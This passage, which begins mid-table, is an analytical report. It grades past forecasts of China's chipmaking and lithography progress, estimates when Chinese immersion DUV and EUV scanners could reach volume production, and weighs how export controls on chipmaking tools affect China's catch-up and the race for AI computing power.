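| Chinese government, 2015 | 40% chip self-sufficiency by 2020 | Own needs | 15.9%, or 5.9% without foreign-owned fabs | Too fast |
| Chinese government, 2015 | 70% chip self-sufficiency by 2025 | Own needs | 17% in 2021 | Too fast |
| Chinese government, 2015 | Half of 90 nm lithography machines made in China before 2020 | Share of home market | Prototype, but no commercial sales | Too fast |
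| Chinese government, 2015 | Immersion DUV machines before 2025 | "Domestic production", undefined | In tests in 2025 and 2026 | Too fast |
| Chinese government, 2016 | 28 nm immersion machines by 2020 | Undefined | In tests in 2025 and 2026 | Too fast by at least five years |
| Chinese government, 2016 | 14 nm etching machines by 2020 | Undefined | AMEC reports sales for 7 nm lines | Probably met |
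| Khan and Flynn, 2020 | Almost all capacity over a decade behind | Installed capacity | SMIC's first 7 nm chips found in 2022 | Accurate, but too slow as a forecast |
| Khan, 2021 | Six years behind | China's small output against the leading node | 7 nm after four years; no equal to 5 nm after six | Too slow, then too fast |
| Morris Chang, TSMC, 2021 | More than five years behind | Manufacturing, undefined | Four to five years for working chips | About right |
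| Peter Wennink, ASML, 2021 | China will do everything itself in 15 years | Own needs | Due in 2036 | Not yet testable |
| CSET's seven experts, 2021 | Dates for a competitive lithography industry | Undefined | None by late 2026 | Mostly untestable |
| RAND's crowd, 2022 | 3% chance that SMEE lists a new machine that year | Entry on a website | No new entry | Right |
| Gina Raimondo, US government, 2023 | No evidence of 7 nm chips at scale | High-volume manufacturing | Huawei claims over 100 million devices | Too slow as a forecast for phone chips |
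| Christophe Fouquet, ASML, 2024 | 10 to 15 years behind | Undefined | About 5 years for chips, about 20 for machines | Untestable as worded |
| RAND's crowd, 2024 | 37% chance of fast immersion machines before 2026 | Speed suitable for high volume | Prototype in tests | Leaned the right way, probably too fast |
| Social media, 2025 | EUV mass production in 2026 | High-volume manufacturing | No known working chip | Too fast |

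### Imported and domestic machines

The scores support one half of a common view, that Chinese planners overrated domestic tools, but only for lithography. The planners set all three lithography targets too early, while China probably met the etching goal. The three failures are not independent, because the machines are closely related and the government relied mainly on SMEE for all of them.

The other half of the claim, that outsiders underrated what China could do with imported machines, has less support. Khan was two years too pessimistic about 7 nm, and Chang was about right. The largest errors came from readers who treated statements about average capacity or missing evidence as predictions. Surprises also attract more attention than accurate forecasts, so the surprise over SMIC's first 7 nm chips probably makes outsiders' forecasts look worse than they were.

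Still, there is good reason to expect the two kinds of error. A fab with imported scanners starts with machines that already work, while a new toolmaker first has to match their precision. An estimate based only on the EUV ban would also have understated how much equipment China could still buy. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the countrywide export controls restricted only the most advanced tools, and that foreign toolmakers kept supplying vast quantities of other highly capable equipment.

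### How vague milestones protect a claim

Two reviews of Made in China 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions. In January 2021, IC Insights forecast that China would fall far short of its chip goals. In September 2024, Bernstein expected China to beat the plan's targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. IC Insights measured production as a share of consumption, while Bernstein judged each part of the industry separately.

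Evidence about a single machine can also support different conclusions. In 2024, China's industry ministry published a document that listed a domestic DUV scanner. Some took it as proof that China had built its own machine, while Zafar's *China Might Be 15 Years Behind US, ASML In Chipmaking* used it as evidence of a lag of perhaps 15 years. Both could be right, because China could have built its own machine of an older generation.

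Model numbers have caused similar confusion. When the science ministry announced a contract for SMEE's SSC800/10 in December 2025, the "800" led people to think it was the long-awaited 28 nm machine. Later reporting suggested it was an older type that uses 248 nm light. Two years earlier, an SMEE shareholder had announced a 28 nm machine online and promptly deleted the post. If that machine existed, an official could say China met its 2025 target, because the roadmap did not define "domestic production".

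High precision can be equally misleading. Xizhi, a Chinese machine, uses an electron beam to draw circuits directly on the wafer without a mask. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that advanced chipmaking also requires high throughput, and a beam that draws each circuit in turn is slow. Such a machine could match EUV's resolution in a laboratory and still be useless for mass production.

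AI Futures Project criticises a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus about a "fully functional" Chinese EUV machine, because a single prototype might qualify many years before a commercial machine exists. Forecasters who interpret that wording differently can give very different dates even if they expect the same events.

### Who benefits from which estimate

ASML earns a large part of its revenue in China, and Fortune (2023) described how further restrictions could damage its business. Wennink's warnings that China would eventually build its own machines supported his case against controls. He also argued that controls would hurt the American economy, according to Bloomberg's *ASML CEO says controlling chip sales to China won’t work*. His doubts about whether China could copy top lithography would have reassured ASML's investors. He may have believed both claims, and both could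 be true over 15 years, but neither is a neutral estimate.

Raimondo's department had written the controls, so she had a reason to play down a phone that seemed to show their limits. The House committee and AEI want tighter controls, and Chinese success with imported machines strengthens their argument. Even so, the imports are real, and output figures from other sources support AEI's claim about volume.

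RAND's volunteers had no obvious stake in the answer and received no score for it, yet they too probably expected Chinese machines too soon.

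## When could China mass-produce its own advanced lithography machines?

Forecasts range from 2028 to 2044, but much of the difference comes from different definitions of success. The early dates mostly refer to working machines or to immersion scanners of unspecified quality, while the late ones refer to fabs making advanced chips in volume on Chinese machines.

### The forecasts and their milestones

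The most detailed forecast was published in June 2026 by AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate. They expect Chinese immersion DUV machines to reach large-scale commercial use for 7 nm chips between 2032 and 2038, and Chinese EUV machines to do so for 5 nm chips between 2037 and 2044.

In September 2026, analysts at the bank UBS concluded from Chinese patents, especially those on light sources and lasers, that China was about where ASML had been in 2004. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS expects high-volume production of immersion machines by about 2028–2031 and no Chinese EUV machine within ten years. TNW's headline, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, makes a much weaker claim by replacing "ten years" with "this decade".

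Accounts of the UBS note also differ on what "high-volume" describes. Lianhe Zaobao's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术* refers to the ability to build the scanners in large numbers. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* adds that chipmakers would begin using them to produce chips. Neither describes the chips as 7 nm.

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, was more optimistic in a March 2026 podcast interview. He thought China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030, along with working EUV machines that it could not yet build in quantity.

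China's goal for EUV is less clear. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) describes it as starting mass production by 2028. Reuters' December 2025 investigation of the Shenzhen prototype described it as producing working chips by 2028, and said people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Ahn Jin-ho, the Korean EUV specialist, told The Star that China could demonstrate a single machine but was unlikely to develop one for high-volume manufacturing within a decade.

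The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a Chinese organisation would produce or sell an EUV machine capable of at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030. A machine could meet that test before any fab had used it to make chips commercially. Even a single prototype might settle the Metaculus question, so its dates are not comparable with the others.

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
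| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 2032–2038, 7 nm chips at commercial scale | 2037–2044, 5 nm chips at commercial scale |
| UBS, September 2026 | 2028–2031, high-volume production | No viable machine before about 2036 |
| Patel, March 2026 | By 2030, fully domestic machines | By 2030, working machines but not many |
| Chinese government, as reported | No date reported | 2028, either working chips or mass production |
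| People close to the EUV project | No date reported | 2030, working chips |

Chinese academics and executives from NAURA and YMTC have proposed a more cautious plan for the five years to 2030. By then, according to AI Futures Project, they want stable 14 nm production and a trial run of a 7 nm line that uses only Chinese equipment. A trial in 2030 would put commercial production in the early 2030s.

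### How the base rate works

AI Futures Project measures how long the pioneers took to get from one point to another, then adds that interval to the year when China reached the first point:

forecast = China's start + (pioneer's finish − pioneer's start)

The industry-level version of the estimate starts when serious work on the technology began. The product-level version starts from the ASML machine most similar to China's best machine today. Each version gives an early and a late date, and there are eight calculations in all.

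| Milestone | Pioneer's interval | China's start | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion, industry | First DUV research machine, 1988, to TSMC's 7 nm production, 2018: 30 years | SMEE founded, 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm immersion, industry | ASML's first 248 nm machine, 1991, to 2018: 27 years | SMEE's first 248 nm machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm immersion, product | ASML's machines of 2007 to its 7 nm-capable model, 2015: 8 years | Immersion prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
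| 7 nm immersion, product | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production, 2018: 11 years | Immersion prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry | American consortium, 1997, to TSMC's 5 nm production, 2020: 23 years | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry | The same 23 years | Huawei's push into chipmaking tools, 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV, product | ASML's demonstration machine of 2008 to 2020: 12 years | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
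| 5 nm EUV, product | ASML's demonstration machine of 2006 to 2020: 14 years | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The forecast takes the midpoint of each pair as its median, which gives 2035 and 2034.5 for immersion and 2041 and 2038 for EUV. The ranges show the effect of choosing different dates and do not measure how likely China is to succeed within them.

Rearranging the formula reveals its main assumption:

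forecast = pioneer's finish + (China's start − pioneer's start)

The part in brackets is China's lag at the start, so the method assumes the lag never changes. China's 2025 immersion prototype resembles ASML's machines of 2007, a lag of 18 years. Adding 18 years to 2018, when TSMC was producing at 7 nm, gives 2036.

The result therefore depends heavily on which ASML machine the Chinese one resembles. If the prototype is closer to the first immersion machine that ASML shipped, in 2004, the product-level dates move three years later, from 2033 and 2036 to 2036 and 2039. The industry-level dates are just as sensitive to the starting year. SMEE's first DUV programme failed, and the government started another in 2008. Counting from 2008 moves the early date from 2032 to 2038.

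The same reasoning helps reconcile UBS's forecast with AI Futures Project's. ASML went from its first immersion shipments in 2004 to a volume-production model in 2006, but its customers did not make 7 nm chips until 2018. If China is at ASML's 2004 stage, it could be building immersion scanners in volume by 2030 and still need until the late 2030s to make 7 nm chips with them. For EUV, UBS counts 15 years from 2004 to mass production, and adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041. That agrees with AI Futures Project's forecast, but both rely on ASML's history, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the date is right.

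### Testing the method on earlier followers

Samsung would have beaten a forecast of this kind. It began selling 64K DRAM in 1984, four years after Hitachi. The leaders took 11 years to get from the 64K chip to the 16M, so the method would have predicted a 16M chip from Samsung in 1995. Samsung mass-produced one in 1991.

If China shortened ASML's intervals in the same proportion, the product-level dates would be 2030–2032 for immersion and 2033–2034 for EUV. But Samsung could buy the machines it needed, whereas a Chinese toolmaker also has to develop many of the parts.

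China's own record in lithography is a closer test of the method. ASML took 13 years to get from its first 248 nm machine to its first immersion shipment. SMEE's first 248 nm machine dates from 2011, so the method would have predicted a Chinese immersion machine in 2024. SMIC began testing one in 2025. Chinese toolmakers therefore moved at about ASML's pace, even though they knew in advance which approaches had worked. This is only one case, and a company other than SMEE built the immersion machine. For most of that time, Chinese fabs could buy what they wanted from ASML and had little reason to help a local supplier. They have more reason now, so the next stage could go faster.

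The 11 years from ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm chips may also overstate the engineering time. Immersion scanners reached their maximum numerical aperture of 1.35 in 2007, and later models mainly improved accuracy and speed. Chipmakers worked through several nodes before they wanted 7 nm, so some of those 11 years were spent waiting for customers. SMIC already has a 7 nm process, so it could use a sufficiently accurate scanner as soon as one was available.

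Estimates based on ASML's history can also be too early because they assume that China will succeed, and ASML is the only company that has succeeded in EUV. Nikon and Canon gave up, despite having far more experience than any Chinese toolmaker. A government is less likely than Nikon to stop for lack of money, but money might not solve every problem.

Nikon also built a working immersion machine, so it is a second successful case. AI Futures Project leaves it out because ASML had 98.7% of the immersion market in 2024, but market share is a poor reason to ignore how long Nikon took.

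### What could shorten the path

China can avoid some of the pioneers' failed experiments. For example, ASML tried liquid xenon as the source of EUV light before settling on tin, and Chinese engineers can start with tin. Knowing the right material doesn't make the parts easier to build, so this knowledge saves more time in early research than in later work on reliability.

Chinese engineers can also study ASML's machines directly. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project, and engineers could take some apart. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML more than once, and former ASML staff have helped with China's EUV prototype.

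State money could remove an obstacle that ASML faced. Its suppliers needed a business case before they would invest in parts for EUV, and they could not be sure that EUV would ever be profitable. The third phase of China's national chip fund has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its stated targets. That is about nine times what ASML spent on research in 2025, but the money has to support the whole chip industry. It can pay for work on several designs at once, but it does much less to speed up a test that must run for months before a fault appears.

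AI could help write the millions of lines of software that a scanner depends on, and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. AI Futures Project considers the size of this effect a major uncertainty. If, for illustration, software and simulation took up a fifth of the 12 to 14 years from demonstration machine to commercial EUV, then eliminating all of that work would save China less than three years. To save more time, AI would have to speed up the physical experiments, perhaps through automated laboratories.

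China could also try a different light source, though this is more speculative. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to use a particle accelerator that packs electrons into very short bunches, which then emit EUV light. If this worked, it could provide far more power than today's Chinese sources. But the lithography machine would still need the mirrors, stages and resists that China lacks.

### What could lengthen it

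ASML's most important suppliers were already world leaders when it began work on EUV. Zeiss had decades of experience in optics and Trumpf in lasers, whereas many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research. Late deliveries from suppliers have limited production of the new immersion machines in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

One missing component can delay the whole machine. If a scanner needs ten difficult components, and each independently has a 90% chance of being ready by a given year, the chance that all ten are ready is only 35% (0.9¹⁰). Progress on most components can therefore look impressive years before China has a complete domestic machine.

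Fabs matter nearly as much as suppliers in developing lithography machines. TrendForce (2025) argues that the hardest thing to copy is the information ASML has gathered over three decades from fabs running its machines in high volume. TSMC's head of EUV described his company and ASML as "one team". SMIC is a less capable partner, with revenue of $8 billion in 2024 compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025.

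Export controls on other tools make this harder. To judge a 5 nm EUV machine, a fab has to etch the pattern accurately and then measure it. China is good at etching but weak in measurement and inspection. The problem is smaller for immersion machines because SMIC already has working 7 nm lines. It could replace one ASML scanner with a Chinese one, keep everything else the same, and compare the wafers.

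On balance, China will probably mass-produce immersion scanners sooner than EUV scanners. Chinese fabs already have the 7 nm process, the other tools it needs and hundreds of foreign immersion scanners to compare domestic ones against, so 7 nm production on domestic scanners is at least as plausible in the early 2030s as in the mid-2030s. They have none of these advantages for EUV, and the late 2030s remain a reasonable central estimate for it.

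China looks unlikely to have an EUV machine fast enough to satisfy RAND's question before 2030. If the 2025 prototype matches ASML's machines of 2006 or 2008 and China progresses at ASML's pace, it would reach ASML's 2010 or 2012 level by the end of 2029. ASML had still not shipped its first EUV production system in 2012. Patel's view is closer to the base rate than it first appears, because he says ASML needed five to seven years to get from working EUV machines to mass production. Adding that to 2030 gives 2035–2037 for mass production in China.

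### What the July 2026 reports changed

On 28 July 2026, Potkin reported that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun producing immersion machines. ChinaTechNews.com contrasted this with the "barely a month old" forecast of the mid-2030s, and said in its headline that analysts had written off China's ambitions. It also presented the middle of the forecast as the earliest date in that headline, when the earliest date was 2032. James instead used the latest of the four immersion dates, writing in his headline that China would complete its first viable 7 nm-capable scanner "by 2038".

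The reports are about making the machines, while the forecast is about large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips. Aishengna's scanners are 28 nm-class machines that fabs are still testing.

The news was also close to what AI Futures Project had assumed. The project knew that Yuliangsheng, whose team later joined Aishengna, was aiming for mass production in 2027. It expected the machine to resemble ASML's 2009 model, which could make 28 nm chips but was still some way from high-volume 7 nm production. Building five machines in 2026 puts China at most slightly ahead of that schedule.

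The forecast would be wrong if, well before 2032, SMIC or another Chinese fab used domestic scanners for the most demanding layers of 7 nm chips, on thousands of wafers a month and with yields close to those from ASML's machines. A new phone would not prove this, because taking apart its chip doesn't reveal who made the scanner. Repeat orders for domestic scanners from fabs that had finished testing them would be better evidence, especially if those fabs also bought fewer ASML machines while they were still free to buy them. Tom's Hardware expects volume use to leave traces such as procurement records, even if the chipmakers stay silent.

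### From the first machines to volume

Aishengna reportedly plans to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its own immersion capacity for 2026 at around 130 machines. Its finance chief said it would ship about that many, roughly the same as in 2025. ASML sold 45 in the third quarter alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

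Aishengna's output in 2026 would be about 4% of ASML's. ASML plans to add 30% in 2027, which would take it to about 169 machines, so Aishengna's 20 machines would be about 12% of that.

China's imports of about 180 DUV machines over four years, or 45 a year, are a better guide to what it needs than ASML's worldwide output, since China does not have to supply Taiwan and Korea. If Aishengna builds 20 machines in 2027 and then grows by 30% a year, it will make about 44 in 2030 but won't pass 130 until 2035. Patel suggested that China might make around 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, though he called this "a shot in the dark". Reaching 100 from 20 in 2027 would require growth of about 71% a year.

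Even a small fleet could support substantial production if the machines were accurate enough. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip needs 34 lithography steps without EUV. A scanner that exposes 140 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes about 80,600 exposures in a 30-day month, enough for about 2,400 finished wafers. At that rate, the 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 could support about 59,000 wafers a month, roughly equal to SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026.

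At 60 wafers an hour and 60% availability, the same 25 machines could still support about 19,000 wafers a month, close to the lower estimate of China's current advanced output. Both calculations assume that a Chinese scanner can align 7 nm layers as well as an ASML one, which no test results have yet shown.

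## Do export controls prolong a chokepoint or hasten its end?

Chinese fabs would have little reason to test Aishengna's immersion scanner if they could count on buying ASML's. Critics therefore argue that export controls are creating the competitor that will make them useless. Supporters answer that China was always going to build its own tools and that controls slow that work. Both sides may be right, because controls can shorten ASML's monopoly and still keep advanced chips from China in years when it would otherwise have had them.

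### How a ban works in both directions

A ban can prolong a lead by cutting the follower off from components and expertise as well as finished machines. Until October 2022, foreign companies could generally sell components and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers. Foreign toolmakers also helped Chinese fabs plan production lines and repair machines, and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes, according to Gregory Allen of CSIS. Without such help, a Chinese toolmaker has to develop more parts itself and repeat mistakes that others made years ago.

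The same ban can shorten the lead by giving local toolmakers customers. Fabs that would otherwise avoid an unproven local machine now have to help improve it. The local government also has more reason to pay for that work, and the foreign leader loses sales that fund its research.

Which effect is larger depends on what the follower lacks. AMEC already had a usable etching machine when the controls tightened, so guaranteed customers may have helped it more than the loss of foreign parts hurt. No Chinese company had an EUV machine to sell to the customers who wanted one.

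### Plans, money and orders

China's plans for self-sufficiency in chips came before the controls. Allen cites a 2006 science plan that called for it and a state investment in AMEC in 2015. NAURA received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, a year before the countrywide controls. Allen also found that total research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew extremely fast after 2015, but that this growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. If the controls had caused a boom, growth should have sped up. His data leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, so the data are weak evidence about lithography.

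The critics have a stronger case on orders for Chinese suppliers. In American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), Paul Triolo argues that Chinese fabs would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools if the controls had not forced them to. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* likewise says that decades of official pressure to buy Chinese chips had disappointing results until buyers began to fear losing their foreign suppliers.

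The flash memory maker YMTC acted on that fear before any significant American controls applied to it. In April 2018 the US government restricted sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. The next year YMTC began removing American technology from its production, work that occupied more than 800 people full-time at the company and its suppliers. Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese companies want local suppliers more, but he points out that this does not necessarily mean they will get them sooner.

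In 2022 Washington stopped American companies from supplying YMTC or servicing its machines. Allen says controls reversed some of China's progress in flash memory, perhaps only temporarily. Triolo reports that AMEC and NAURA have replaced American suppliers at YMTC, CXMT and SMIC, and have gained production experience much sooner than they otherwise would have. He says YMTC now has one advanced line with only domestic tools and reportedly plans an entire fab equipped the same way.

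Triolo relies heavily on unnamed industry sources, and he gives neither the yield nor the output of YMTC's domestic line. If he is right, the ban set YMTC back but also deprived American toolmakers of a customer they are unlikely to regain. SMIC would find it harder to build a domestic line, because logic chips depend much more on advanced lithography than flash memory does.

### What market shares can show

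Chinese toolmakers are gaining share at home, but estimates of how much differ widely. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts their share at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, a rise of almost four percentage points a year, and Yole expects about three points a year until 2030. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) reports a Chinese industry association's figure of 35% for 2025, up ten points in a year. The CSIS paper on localization compares that 35% with 10–15% before the controls. This comparison may exaggerate the rise because it combines two ways of counting.

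Other causes contributed too. According to TrendForce, Chinese fabs that add capacity have to buy more than half of the equipment domestically. Triolo describes this as unwritten guidance that officials apply flexibly and mostly to older nodes. Beijing could have imposed such a rule without export controls, although fabs would probably have resisted it more.

Comparing products also makes the controls look less decisive. Chinese suppliers have over 40% of the home market in etching and thin-film deposition, where they were already strong. Allen concludes from a 2024 review by Bernstein that China's progress depended on how complex each product was, not on how strictly Washington controlled it. China also came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells, which the United States never controlled, so leaving a product uncontrolled evidently doesn't protect the leader's market.

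A better test would compare two Chinese fabs that lost American tools at different times. YMTC lost them in 2022 and CXMT, by Triolo's account, in January 2025. The effect of the ban would be roughly

effect = change in YMTC's domestic share − change in CXMT's domestic share

As an invented example, suppose domestic tools rose from 15% to 50% of YMTC's purchases between 2021 and 2024, and from 15% to 30% of CXMT's. The ban would account for 20 of the 35 points in YMTC's increase, and causes common to both companies for the other 15. The 20-point estimate would understate the effect of controls in general, because CXMT could see what had happened to YMTC and prepare.

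Purchases are also a poor measure of quality. To learn whether controls have made Chinese tools better, researchers would need data on the tools' yield and downtime, and on repeat orders from fabs that were free to buy foreign tools. Chinese fabs rarely publish such data.

### Have the controls starved the leaders of revenue?

Export controls had not ended the chokepoint in chipmaking tools by the end of 2025. American toolmakers first warned of a "death spiral", but they did very well in their first two years under the controls, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. Allen found that revenue at the three largest grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. They still earned $19 billion there in fiscal 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues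 while margins slipped*. Some of these sales came from customers stockpiling tools, which reduces later orders. Toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China would have grown much faster if customers had not been working to remove American machines from their production lines.

ASML offers early evidence of what happens when Chinese orders fall. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* puts China's share of ASML's machine sales at 41% in 2024, 33% in 2025 and 14% in the second quarter of 2026. ASML's total sales still reached a quarterly record in 2026, as chipmakers elsewhere expanded. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in 2024 that ASML bases its forecasts on world demand for wafers, wherever fabs process them. That implies that buyers elsewhere would replace lost Chinese orders. This is less likely for older chips, in which few companies outside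 China want to invest, and it would be less likely for all chips in a slump.

*Decoupling Risks*, by ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants controls kept to a minimum, estimates how losing revenue from China would affect American chipmakers' research. It assumes that they lose all their Chinese sales, about $77 billion in the first year, and continue to spend 17.7% of revenue on research. Their research spending therefore falls by about $14 billion, from $56 billion. The model divides the lost sales among competitors in proportion to their existing market shares, so Korean firms gain about $21 billion and Chinese firms only $9 billion.

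No government has imposed a break that complete, and the model covers chips but not chipmaking tools. In ITIF's mildest scenario, a 10% loss of Chinese sales, research spending would fall by $1.4 billion, or about 2%. The model also cannot show whether controls help China catch up, because Chinese firms in it gain sales without their technology improving.

IO+ thinks the MATCH Act could put $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. If ASML lost those sales, its research budget would fall by about $1.3 billion, or roughly a quarter, under ITIF's rule. The company could instead protect its research and accept lower profits, at least for a few years.

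### How the design of a control changes its effect

When an export control leaves buyers time to buy, they tend to stockpile. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's best immersion scanners in 2023, Chinese fabs bought the next model down, the NXT:1980i. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, estimates that they bought about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025, more than two-thirds of ASML's immersion sales. Tom's Hardware notes that those numbers can't be confirmed from ASML's accounts, although its Chinese sales surged in both years. Many machines went into storage. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive said that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought.

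Even if Aishengna meets its reported plans for 2026 and 2027 and then expands by 30% a year, it will take until the end of 2031 to build as many machines as Chinese fabs imported in 2024 and 2025. At the 2024–25 pace, the fabs could import about 60 more in the 240 days that one version of the MATCH Act would give allies. According to World Journal's *美智庫籲美及盟友 「全面禁止」向中國出口DUV設備*, CTS thinks one NXT:1980i could support production of over 100,000 processors like Huawei's Ascend 910C a year, if the fab has enough of the other equipment.

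Gaps between allies' rules weaken a control but still leave China with an incentive to replace the tools. When American rules covered only goods shipped from the United States, toolmakers could supply China from factories abroad. In 2020 KLA's chief executive told investors that a new rule would affect the machines it made in California, but KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore. By 2025 tools shipped directly from the United States to China were worth about $2 billion, roughly a tenth of what the three largest American toolmakers earned there.

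The Dutch gap concerns how Chinese fabs use the machines. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a House committee that the Netherlands lets some Chinese companies buy the NXT:1980i to make older chips, but that the machines then go into storage or to advanced production lines. Allen warns that such half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits.

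Controls on components work differently from controls on machines. Aishengna's scanner depends on critical foreign parts, mostly Japanese, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. Withholding those parts would slow Aishengna without sending it new customers. Chinese component makers would gain guaranteed orders, as toolmakers do under a ban on machines, but they may be several years from a usable substitute.

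A servicing ban can affect machines that fabs have already stockpiled, but it could also help a competitor. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, expects that Aishengna would take over ASML's machines in China, dismantle them, study their data and hire ASML's local staff. YMTC has continued to operate since it lost American servicing in 2022. A ban would therefore probably do the most harm in its first years, before local engineers learned to do the repairs.

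The evidence favours controls that cover few types of tool but apply to every fab in China. AEI recommends limits based on a machine's technical performance, with a countrywide presumption of denial to prevent the diversion that Ball describes. Extending the ban to ordinary cleaning and etching tools would mainly give Chinese toolmakers a market they can already serve. Lithography is the best candidate for strict control, and CSET called it the primary chokepoint as early as 2019. But even a broad ban on lithography tools would hurt other countries, because China could not expand its large output of 28 nm chips without more DUV machines.

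Triolo thinks that only relaxing the controls could now hold Chinese toolmakers back. That might have worked before 2018, but a fab that has lost its foreign suppliers once has good reason to keep a local one, even if Washington lets them return.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose the leading fabs are at 2 nm, three nodes beyond 7 nm (5, 3 and 2 nm), and add a node every two to three years, while a follower without EUV stays at 7 nm. The table counts completed nodes. In its last column, the follower gets EUV machines in year eight, immediately starts making 5 nm chips and reaches 3 nm two years later.

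| Year | Gap if the follower stays at 7 nm | Gap if it gets EUV in year eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 nodes | 3 nodes |
| 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| 8 | 5–7 | 4–6 |
| 10 | 6–8 | 4–6 |

If each node lets a chip do 1.3 times as much computing for the same money and electricity, the leader's three-node lead at the start gives it a 2.2-fold advantage (1.3³). By year ten the advantage is 4.8 to 8.2-fold if the follower is still at 7 nm. If the follower has EUV from year eight, it is 2.9 to 4.8-fold, still more than at the start. If the leader then takes 30 months per node and the follower 15, closing the remaining gap of four to six nodes takes another 10 to 15 years.

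Real fabs do improve. SMIC has already moved from its first 7 nm process towards 5 nm density, though Bernstein's David Dai told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips further with the tools they have. Each improvement is also expensive. In Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, the lithography expert Chris Mack says that three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper when it replaces four or more.

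A follower can partly make up for weaker chips by making more of them, so the number of scanners matters as well as the node. Nick Brown, a co-author of the CTS estimate, gives two projections in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. If imports stopped, China's existing scanners could support AI chip production only about a tenth as large as America's through 2035, even if they were used for nothing else. If imports continued at the 2024–25 rate, China might come close to parity within ten years. The second projection is closer to a worst case for Washington than a central forecast, because Brown favours a ban and his projections assume that China replaces the other tools it needs.

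The example also shows why it can be misleading to criticize controls for hastening the end of a chokepoint. Suppose that under open trade the follower would have bought EUV machines from the start and built its own only in year 15. The controls would then have ended the supplier's monopoly seven years early. But under open trade the follower could have bought the machines throughout those 15 years, so the longer monopoly would be valuable only to a government that meant to cut off supplies later, perhaps in a war. By then the follower would own many EUV machines and could have taken some apart.

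### If the decisive years come early

Some analysts of AI competition think a delay of even a few years could be decisive, because they expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to arrive soon and to give whoever has the most computing power a large economic and military advantage. Brown argues that stopping DUV exports would preserve the American lead in computing into the 2030s. Anthropic, an American AI developer with a commercial interest in the outcome, told the US government in 2025 that the country's dominance in AI depends on keeping that lead.

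The case for export controls depends on when transformative AI arrives, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. If it arrives within two or three years, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has predicted, controls could limit China's use of it at the decisive time. If it takes a decade or more, China may become self-sufficient first, and the controls will have hurt American companies and sped up China's independence. The technology writer Ben Thompson is among those who doubt the controls for this reason.

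The argument for EUV controls may still hold if advanced AI is a decade away. In the example above, controls help if the decisive years come before year eight. They do harm between years eight and 15, but only if Washington could have imposed an effective ban at that point. After year 15 the follower has its own machines either way. Volume production on Chinese EUV machines looks more likely in the late 2030s than sooner, so controls could still be holding China back if advanced AI arrived in 2035. By then, however, China could already be making 7 nm chips on its own immersion scanners.

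CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* objects that China need not follow the path from DUV to EUV and will probably look for a way around it. Chinese developers have also done well with fewer chips. James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief that the most capable AI needs ever more computing power, while any given level of capability needs less each year. A follower with limited computing power therefore eventually reaches the leader's current level. The delay is decisive only if the leader can turn being first into a lasting advantage, and nobody has yet shown that it can.

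Equipment controls also can't stop China from getting computing power from abroad. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimates that China has Chinese-designed chips equal to about a million of Nvidia's H100 processors, compared with more than 30 million in the United States. By his count, Chinese users have access to almost another million through data centres in Southeast Asia. If rented and imported chips remain available, a ban on scanners will delay China less than the gap in nodes suggests.
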